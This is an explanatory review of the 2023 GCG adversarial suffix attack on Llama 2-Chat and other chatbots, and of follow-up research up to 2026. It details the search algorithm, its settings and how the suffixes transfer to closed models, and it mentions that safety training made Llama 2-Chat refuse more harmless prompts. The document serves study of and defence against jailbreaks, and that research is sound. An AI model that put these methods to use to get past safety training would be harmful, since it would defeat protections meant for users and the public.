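# The 2023 adversarial suffix attack on Llama 2-Chat (Zou et al.)

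## Llama 2-Chat's safety training and the state of automatic attacks before July 2023

In July 2023, nine days after Meta released its Llama 2 language models, a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published an automatic method for finding strings of text that make a chatbot answer requests its developers had trained it to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, computed the strings on models that anyone can download. Some also worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, which cast doubt on the training that developers relied on to prevent harmful answers.

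### Tokens, weights and refusals

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for everything that could come next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Llama 2 has a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000 of them. To write an answer, the software picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its tokens:

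$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the prompt and $H$ is the length of the answer.

The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in three sizes, with roughly 7, 13 and 70 billion of them (7B, 13B and 70B). This is called an open-weights release. Outsiders can send questions to a closed model but cannot see its weights. In the first stage of training, Meta adjusted the weights so that the model predicted the next token well across 2 trillion tokens of public text. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLAMA 2* that Meta chose not to remove toxic material from this text. They reasoned that a model that has seen such material is more useful for tasks like detecting hate speech and needs fewer examples later to learn what to avoid. A classifier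 rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic.

That later stage is safety training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who co-developed the July attack, described it in a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023). Developers add examples in which a refusal follows a harmful request, and the model generalizes from a few of them to other harmful requests. In Kolter's view, this training hides what the model knows without erasing it. He offered that as an interpretation and did not measure it, but it is consistent with Meta's decision to leave the toxic text in.

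Users had for some time been getting around refusals with handwritten prompts known as jailbreaks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe an early one, used against ChatGPT, in which the user posed as a researcher who needed test cases of things a model should not say. Jailbreaks take ingenuity to write and, according to Zou and colleagues, are brittle in practice.

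A user attempting an attack controls only their own message, which is one part of the model's input. The chatbot's software places that message after a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) and before a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

### Adversarial examples in image recognition

The idea of automating the search for attacks came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made a network misclassify pictures by adding a barely perceptible change to them. They found the change by maximizing the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. An input built this way to make a model make a mistake is called an adversarial example.

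What makes the search cheap is the gradient. For every number in the input, it gives the direction and the rate at which the error would change if that number moved slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), needed a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the weights and $J$ is the error. The attacker shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, choosing the direction that raises the error. One of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change too slight to notice.

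Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack that uses the target's own weights is called a white-box attack. Someone without those weights can still compute an adversarial example on a different model and try it on the target. If it works, the attack has transferred. Researchers also found universal perturbations, which are single changes that mislead a model on many inputs. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) traces both phenomena through a decade of work on images and notes that transfer occurs even between models with different designs and training data. By 2023, anyone who knew the image research had reason to ask whether one string of text could mislead many chatbots.

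### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Llama 2-Chat is the version of Llama 2 that Meta tuned for conversation. Touvron and colleagues describe the three steps of its safety training in more detail than commercial developers usually give.

Meta began the safety training with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts that might draw an unsafe answer, along with the answers the model should have given. The guidelines asked them to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and add further information if possible. Meta added these examples to a general collection of 27,540 written answers and tuned the model to reproduce them. After a few thousand safety examples, the model was writing safe answers with more detail than the average annotator's, so Meta moved on to the next stage of training.

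The second step was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and no longer write them. An annotator wrote a provocative prompt, looked at two or more answers from the model and picked the safest. From these choices Meta trained a reward model, a copy of the chat model that outputs a single score in place of a next token. Its training minimized

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\right)$$

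where $r$ is the score, $y_c$ the answer that the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one that the annotator rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by more than the margin $m$, and Meta set a larger margin where the annotator's preference was strong.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful to the user but unsafe. Meta then trained the chat model to produce answers that scored well. In the early rounds, it sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model on the best one. Later rounds added a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. For this algorithm,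 Meta used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

The last step was context distillation. Meta put a safety instruction before a hostile prompt, such as one telling the model that it was a safe and responsible assistant, and collected the more careful answer. It then trained the model on the prompt and that answer with the instruction removed, so that the model would respond as if the instruction were still there. Because overusing the technique made answers vague, Meta kept a distilled answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the original.

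Safety training clearly changed how the model answered ordinary requests. When Meta asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version of the model wrote one, while a late version refused and explained why. The model also began refusing more harmless requests. Meta assembled 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the share the model refused rose from 15% to 27% as the amount of safety data grew. One prompt asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and the model replied with a warning about cocaine. On everyday prompts, false refusals rose only from 0.006% to about 0.05%.

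### Meta's own tests

Meta then had people attack the model, a practice known as red teaming. More than 350 people took part over several months, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Meta tracked the average number of prompts per person per hour that produced an answer violating its safety guidelines. For the 7B model, this average fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Each new version also rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one.

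For the final evaluation, Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, of which 1,351 were single messages and 623 were longer conversations. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. The annotators agreed closely with one another. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than that of the other models tested, which included ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chatbot built on the first LLaMA. The rate was around 4% for the 34B version, which Meta held back for lack of time to red-team it sufficiently. Touvron and colleagues warn, though, that the prompts were limited and that the content standards probably favoured Meta's own models.

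A more important limit for what followed is that Meta instructed its annotators to try attacks a person would think of and type: psychological manipulation such as appeals to authority, as well as false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English. Touvron and colleagues report no gradient-based search for inputs that break the model, although Meta had the weights and could have run one. In an appendix on automatic benchmarks, they acknowledge that such tests may not adequately cover inputs designed to exploit weaknesses. The figure of 0.45 is good evidence that skilled people found the model hard to mislead, but it doesn't show how the model would behave on text that no person would write.

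### Why text resisted automatic search

In July 2023 Meta could have argued that no automatic search for adversarial prompts was known to work. An attacker can alter an image by making a pixel slightly brighter or darker, and the gradient shows which way to change it. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted slightly in the same way. The model does convert each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and everything it computes after that is smooth enough to have a gradient. But an attacker who follows that gradient ends up with numbers that match no token and therefore can't be typed into a chat window. Kolter considers this the main reason why searching among embeddings had failed to produce usable attacks on real systems. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about $10^{90}$ forms.

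Several methods addressed the difficulty of optimizing over discrete tokens. HotFlip (2017) and AutoPrompt (2020) used the gradient only to choose which replacement tokens to test. GBDA (2021) replaced the discrete choice between tokens with a smooth approximation. In early 2023, Jones and colleagues introduced ARCA, which searched for a prompt that would make a model output a chosen string and outperformed its predecessors.

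In June 2023, a month before Llama 2 came out, Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA on three models. These were GPT-2, an old model with no chat or safety training, LLaMA without safety training, and Vicuna, which they treated as the aligned model of the three. They took harmless conversations and let each attack choose up to 30 tokens inside the user's message, either before or after the question. An attack succeeded if the answer contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The search targeted only the opening words of the answer, because the researchers had noticed that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with it.

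| Model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The better attack's success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, but Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attacks were too weak to show whether safety training had helped. To check, they put huge numbers of token sequences in front of a fixed piece of text and recorded which next tokens GPT-2 rarely produced. After "Barack", for example, the model nearly always continues with "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make it produce a closing bracket. They kept cases in which the rare token had a probability of about one in a million. Brute force had already found at least one sequence that produced the rare token in each case, so every case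 was known to be solvable.

On a model with no safety training, ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases known to have a solution, and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens available, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the attacks missed most of the known solutions, their failure against Vicuna was no evidence that Vicuna was safe.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked three open systems that accept pictures as well as text, Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, by following the gradient back to the pixels. They obtained the toxic output they wanted in every case. Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA both generate text with Vicuna, on which the best text attack had a success rate of 8%. The comparison is not exact, because a picture reaches the language model as numbers that need not match any token. Success with pictures therefore does not prove that a string of words would work as well, and Carlini and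 colleagues only conjectured that a better text attack might draw harmful output from an aligned model. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, also co-wrote the July paper. Its search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, as earlier attacks had.

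## The July 2023 attack: method and results

GCG adds a 20-token suffix after the user's request. The suffix starts as a row of exclamation marks, which the search replaces with other tokens to make a refusal less likely. The rest of the input stays fixed. Each part of the method had existed in a similar form before, and Zou and colleagues attribute its success to how they combined the parts.

### The objective

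Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model start its reply by agreeing and repeating the request. If a user asks how to bake bread, the target is "Sure, here is how to bake bread". They saw two problems with targeting a complete harmful answer instead. A request has many possible answers, and the model may assign the chosen one a lower probability than others. A suffix tuned to one answer would also be of little use for other requests.

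Users had already tried telling chatbots to begin their answers with "Sure", with limited success. The suffix instead makes the model more likely to begin this way by itself, and a model that has done so usually goes on to answer. Kolter said this works much better than writing the assistant's agreement into the prompt.

The search needs a single number, the loss, that falls as the target becomes more likely:

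$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ marks the $H$ tokens of the target. The probability of a phrase is a product of token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term for each token. Wang, one of the paper's co-authors, writes the objective in this form in the slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*.

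Suppose the target is just "Sure, here is", and count it as three tokens. Without a good suffix, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02. Once "Sure" is in place, each of the other two tokens has a probability of 0.9. The loss is then

$$-\ln 0.02-\ln 0.9-\ln 0.9 \approx 3.91+0.105+0.105 = 4.12$$

If a better suffix raises the first probability to 0.6, the loss drops to 0.72, and the probability of the whole phrase rises from under 2% to about 49%. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first token. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports the same pattern in real searches. When a suffix had a low total loss but failed, the loss was much higher on the first token than on the later ones. The model tended to open with a word like "Sorry" and then refuse.

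An attacker might target only the first token of the reply, which had often been enough in attacks that used pictures. With text, however, the search could settle on a suffix that changes the subject, such as one asking the model to forget the request and tell a joke. That suffix would also make "Sure" likely, but the reply would be a joke. Repeating the request in the target makes such a suffix much less useful.

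### One step of the search

The loss tells an attacker how good a suffix is, but not which token to change. For that, GCG uses the gradient. Inside the model, each token starts as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. To stay among real tokens, GCG takes the gradient with respect to this one-hot vector, $e_{x_i}$ at position $i$, and not with respect to the embedding that the model makes from it:

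$$\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$$

The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary. It estimates how the loss would respond if the attacker mixed a little of that token into position $i$. The estimate is often wrong about a complete swap, so GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and then runs the model to find out which swaps really help. With the paper's settings, one step on Llama 2 goes as follows:

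1. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all 20 positions. They cover some 640,000 possible swaps (20 positions times 32,000 tokens).
2. At each position, the search keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. It draws 512 of those at random and computes the exact loss for each. Every candidate differs from the current suffix in one token, because the gradients mean little further away.
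4. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The search repeats this 500 times, so it tests about 256,000 candidates in all. Kolter called it "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradient information, and said that the team's more elaborate ideas had not done much better. *AnchorRep*, a 2026 paper on a defence, still tests models with the same settings of 20 tokens, 256 replacements, 512 candidates and 500 steps.

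GCG is a small modification of AutoPrompt, which Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed to find out what language models know, not to attack them. For example, they searched for tokens that would get a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative without further training. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its 512 tests over all 20 positions. Spreading the tests helps, plausibly because a position chosen in advance may have no good replacement at that moment, which wastes the whole step.

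### One suffix for many requests and models

The search described so far produces a suffix for one request. To obtain a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues trained a single suffix on 25 harmful requests, each with its own target phrase. To make the shortlist, they clipped each request's gradient to unit length and added the gradients together. The clipping limits how far any one request can dominate the shortlist. They then chose the candidate with the lowest total loss across the requests.

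The search begins with only the first request and adds the next one each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. This gave better results than training on all 25 from the start.

The attacker can also add gradients across models that have the same tokenizer. Such models split text into the same numbered tokens, so their gradients refer to the same list of replacements. The attacker can then look for a suffix that lowers the loss on all of them. Zou and colleagues did this hoping that a suffix that worked on several models would also work on ones they had no access to.

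Most of the resulting text looks like noise, but some is readable. One suffix included an instruction to restate the first sentence beginning with "Sure", which is close to the attack's objective. Kolter mentioned another recurring phrase that people had already discovered by hand. Zou and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that readable fragments were more common when they trained on several requests and models.

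### AdvBench and the measure of success

Zou and colleagues created a test set, AdvBench, because no existing one suited the attack. The first part contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats, between 3 and 44 tokens long. An attack succeeds if the model outputs the string exactly. The second part contains 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed.

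To generate AdvBench's entries, the researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 requests themselves, showed an uncensored version of Vicuna five of these at a time and asked it for ten more. This was quick, but the requests overlap heavily. *HarmBench* (2024), a later comparison of attacks, counts only 58 distinct behaviours among them, and Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, point out that 25 of the requests contain the word "bomb". When a suffix is trained on some AdvBench requests and tested on others, the test requests will therefore often be similar to the training requests.

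Zou and colleagues write that judging compliance may require a person. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows their procedure, describes a cruder check that counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Pure nonsense would therefore count as a success. Some real successes would be missed, because the list also includes "illegal". When Kolter demonstrated the attack live, ChatGPT explained how to hotwire a car but remarked that doing so was illegal, so the check would have classed that answer as a refusal.

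### White-box results

Zou and colleagues first attacked the 7B versions of Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat, using the models' weights in the search. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, a 2023 method that adjusts embeddings while repeatedly moving them to the nearest real tokens. Each method could choose 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. When the goal was to make the model output an exact string, these tokens made up the user's whole message.

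| Test | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama 2-Chat, GCG | Llama 2-Chat, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string, one search each (100 strings) | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Request, one suffix each (100 requests) | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Universal suffix, the 25 training requests | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| Universal suffix, 100 held-out requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

GBDA and PEZ produced none of the exact strings, and their success rates in the other tests never exceeded 11% on Vicuna or 1% on Llama 2-Chat. The comparison leaves out ARCA, which had done better than GBDA in the June tests, so the paper doesn't show how much GCG improved on the strongest earlier method.

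AutoPrompt is the most informative baseline because it used the same batch size and shortlist size as GCG. The two were about equally good at breaking Vicuna's refusals, so Vicuna would have been vulnerable to a method published in 2020. How each method chose which token to replace mattered on the harder tasks, which were eliciting exact strings from both models and finding a universal suffix for Llama 2-Chat.

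Llama 2-Chat was clearly more resistant than Vicuna. When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each request, it failed on 44 of 100, so the paper overstates the result when it claims success on "a vast majority of instances". Still, a single 20-token suffix got past Meta's safety training on 84 of 100 requests not used in the search.

The universal suffix worked better on Llama 2-Chat than suffixes made for individual requests (84% against 56%), which is odd because a search that has to satisfy only one request should be easier. Zou and colleagues do not explain the difference. A search on a single request may find tokens that make the target phrase likely but leave the tendency to refuse in place, while a suffix that must work on 25 requests may have to weaken refusal more generally. A later paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, partly supports this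 explanation. The best of 50 suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on 92% of harmful requests, and the paper suggests that some suffixes switch off the safety behaviour directly.

Chance may also have contributed to the gap, because the 84% comes from one suffix and another random run could have produced a better or worse one. When Liao and Sun ran both versions of GCG on 30 AdvBench requests with a stricter test of success, they found almost no gap on Llama 2-Chat, with individual suffixes succeeding on 20% of requests and a universal suffix on 23%. On another 100 requests the rates were 1% and 39%, but Liao and Sun had chosen 56 of those requests because individual suffixes had already failed on them, which exaggerates the difference.

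### Transfer to closed models

For the attack on closed models, Zou and colleagues made three universal suffixes from the same 25 requests. They computed two on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, with different random starts. For the third, they added the 7B and 13B versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot from the LLaMA family. They then appended the suffixes to 388 other harmful requests and sent these to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the models behind ChatGPT), two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's PaLM-2 (the model behind Bard).

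| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
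| Any of these four, tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row contains the paper's best-known results, in which a request counts as broken if at least one of the four suffixes worked. This is a fair measure of what a patient attacker could do, since trying four strings takes a minute, but it overstates how reliable any one suffix is. No single short suffix worked on half or more of the requests for any of the five models.

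PaLM-2's 66.0% success rate is not comparable with the other figures in its row, because PaLM-2 had more chances to fail. Zou and colleagues made GPT and Claude answer with as little randomness as possible, but they left PaLM-2 on its default settings, sampled eight answers and counted a success if any complied. With four suffixes, that allows up to 32 answers for each request.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. The success rate for eliciting exact strings from Llama 2-Chat appears as both 55% and 57%. These differences are too small to affect the main finding that suffixes computed without access to GPT-3.5 raised its rate of harmful answers from about 2% to well over 80%.

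Joining the suffixes helped greatly on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long string and responded with a request for clarification. More searching did not always help either. In the run with four source models, transfer improved during the first half of the 500 steps and then declined while the loss on the source models levelled off. The suffix was apparently becoming too specialized to those models.

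One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the reworded requests then worked. The example of a harmful Claude 2 answer printed in the paper also depended on a preparatory step written by hand. The fully automatic attack almost never worked on Claude 2, and Zou and colleagues suspected that some of the failures were due to a filter in Claude's chat interface that screened messages before they reached the model.

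### Llama 2-Chat's part in the transfer results

None of the suffixes in these transfer tests came from Llama 2-Chat, whose weights the paper used only for the white-box tests. The suffixes that broke GPT-3.5 came from Vicuna and Guanaco, which other developers had built on Meta's earlier LLaMA, and Kolter confirmed in December that the team had attacked "mostly Vicuna". Public accounts of the work left a different impression. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* says the team attacked "Meta's open-source chatbot" before Wang tried the attack on ChatGPT and found, to everyone's surprise, that it worked. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* correctly gives LLaMA 2 as an example of the open models whose weaknesses the researchers had studied.

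Zou and colleagues tested whether the three suffixes transferred to the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat and several other open models, including Pythia, Falcon, MPT and ChatGLM. They report success rates close to 100% on several models they had not used to find the suffixes, and a much lower rate on ChatGLM. The Pythia result means little, because asking the model to start with "Sure, here's" worked equally well. They show the Llama 2-Chat result in a chart but give no number for it in the text. The paper also includes one harmful answer from a Llama 2 chatbot hosted by the company Perplexity, which proves that Llama 2 could be vulnerable but not how often. In 2024, Meade and colleagues computed new suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, but these did not increase the average rate of harmful answers from the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat.

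## What later tests showed about Llama 2-Chat and about transfer, 2023 to 2026

In February 2024 a group that included Zou and Wang published *HarmBench*, which compared 18 attacks on 33 models under uniform rules. GCG succeeded on 31.8% of requests against Llama 2-Chat 7B and 30.2% against the 13B version. The 2023 paper reported 56% on the 7B version with a separate suffix for each request, and 84% with a universal suffix.

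### Why the success rates fell

HarmBench contains 400 text requests: 200 that resemble AdvBench's, 100 that come with background material the answer has to use, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. Against the 7B model, GCG succeeded on 32% of the AdvBench-like requests, about 60% of those with background material and under 3% of those for copyrighted text. Its success rate on the whole set was also 32%, so the new kinds of request do not explain the drop.

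The scoring also became stricter. The HarmBench researchers fine-tuned a copy of the 13B Llama 2-Chat to judge whether a reply carried out the request or clearly tried to. A reply no longer counted as a success just because it lacked a stock refusal phrase. They also fixed reply length at 512 tokens, because under the older phrase-matching checks length alone could change a success rate by up to 30%. How much each change contributed is unclear.

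Under these rules, GCG still succeeded on 90% of the AdvBench-like requests against Vicuna 7B, not far below the 99% of 2023. HarmBench used a newer version of Vicuna built on Llama 2, the same base model as Llama 2-Chat. The gap between Vicuna's 90% and Llama 2-Chat's 32% must therefore come mostly from what each developer did to the base model, and Meta's safety training is the obvious candidate.

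Universal suffixes had, oddly, outperformed individual ones in 2023, but in this test they did worse, succeeding 21% of the time on the 7B model.

### How Llama 2-Chat compared with other models

The table gives HarmBench's detailed results, which differ from the headline figures by a fraction of a point. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the target complies.

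| Attack | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 31.9% | 30.3% | 39.1% | 65.9% |
| GCG, universal suffix | 21.1% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 60.9% |
| PAIR | 9.4% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 53.8% |
| TAP | 9.1% | 14.1% | 13.8% | 51.7% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 38.9% |
| Plain request | 0.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 23.8% |

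The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat were the most robust open models in the comparison, averaged over all attacks. Handwritten jailbreaks, the kind of attack Meta's red team had practised, almost never worked on them. GCG was the most effective attack on all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, so Meta's training protected least against text that no person would write.

HarmBench tested six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It found no correlation between size and robustness within a family, but large differences between families. It concluded that training data and methods matter far more to robustness than size does.

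### What the suffix exploits

Kolter had described safety training as a covering over knowledge that the model keeps. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made this idea more precise in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, where they argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply.

Qi and colleagues found that the 7B Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training. It answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even a model without safety training tends to continue a refusal it has started, so a developer can make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its replies.

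The weakness of this shortcut follows from how a model assigns probability to an answer. If $h$ is a harmful answer to the request $x$, and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero just by making its opening unlikely. Once the answer has begun, the probability of the rest may be as high as it was before training.

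To see whether this had happened in Llama 2-Chat, Qi and colleagues gave the base and chat models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every token. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers began the reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. GCG exploits the same weakness through its target phrase.

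Qi and colleagues trace the problem to ordinary training practice. People who write example answers do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model produces, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, training rarely covers text that follows a harmful opening.

They then trained the 7B Llama 2-Chat further on 256 examples to add the missing case, a reply that begins with a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Half the times an example was used in training, its reply began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer.

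| Attack | Original Llama 2-Chat 7B | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, Qi and colleagues' requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The extra training only slightly reduced the model's general usefulness, but GCG still succeeded on nearly one request in five. Shallow refusals therefore explain only part of the attack's success. The success rate also depends heavily on the requests, as the last two rows show. On the original model, GCG succeeded almost twice as often on AdvBench as on the other set.

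Shallow training is also easy to undo for someone who can change the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, and six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

Later researchers have tried to extend refusal further into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into an unfinished harmful answer reveals a clear signal in the model's internal state that the text is harmful. This signal strengthens as the answer gets longer, so the model apparently still represents the text as harmful while it continues to write. A training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

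What a suffix does inside the model was the subject of a study that Kolter co-wrote. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, started from earlier work on a "refusal direction". To find it, researchers average the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. Adding the result to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal:

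$$\Delta^{\text{push}}=\langle a_{\text{without}},v\rangle-\langle a_{\text{with}},v\rangle$$

Here $v$ is the refusal direction, and the two $a$ terms are the activations without and with the suffix.

The researchers computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, including the 7B Llama 2-Chat, and tried each suffix on requests it was not made for. On Llama 2-Chat, an increase of one standard deviation in a suffix's push away from refusal was associated with odds of success about 35 times as high. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less. This helps explain how one suffix can work on requests about unrelated crimes, because it weakens refusal in general. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

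### Why suffixes transfer between models

In December 2023 Kolter said that his team did not know why the attack transferred, but he thought shared pretraining data was the most likely cause. Models that learn from much the same web text may pick up the same patterns, including some that look meaningless to people but help with prediction, and a suffix may be made of such patterns. He did not think similar architecture was the reason. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output, which might explain why suffixes developed on Vicuna worked on ChatGPT, but not why they worked on other companies' models.

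Results from Meade and colleagues suggest that shared pretraining data is not enough to make suffixes transfer between models. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat come from the same family and were pretrained on the same data, yet suffixes computed on one did not reliably work on the other. This evidence is limited because the searches often failed on the source model too. Suffixes made for the 13B version raised its own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was little effect to transfer.

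The method of safety training made a clearer difference. Across 13 open models, suffixes rarely transferred to those whose developers had used human or automated preferences between answers for safety training, such as Llama 2-Chat. They transferred more often to models trained only to imitate written examples. In one experiment, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama 2 on answers written by Llama 2-Chat. The resulting model answered only 0.2% of plain harmful requests, almost as few as Llama 2-Chat, but it lacked the same resistance to suffixes, and GCG began to break it within the first few steps of the search.

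Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They stress that their results do not contradict the 2023 paper, but they dispute the belief that such suffixes work reliably across models. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), and in its abstract they call the suffixes "not consistently transferable" where they had earlier written "not universal".

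HarmBench also tested closed models, using suffixes computed jointly on the 7B and 13B versions of both Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna. Llama 2-Chat had not been among the source models in 2023.

| Closed model | Plain request | With transferred suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 22.2% | 38.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 20.9% | 22.5% |
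| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 9.7% | 22.3% |
| Claude 1 | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| Claude 2 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.4% | 18.8% |

The suffixes helped most on the older GPT-3.5, which fits the guess about Vicuna's training data, but they also more than doubled the rate on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 1. They made almost no difference on the older GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. These rates are averages over attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the best-known figures from 2023.

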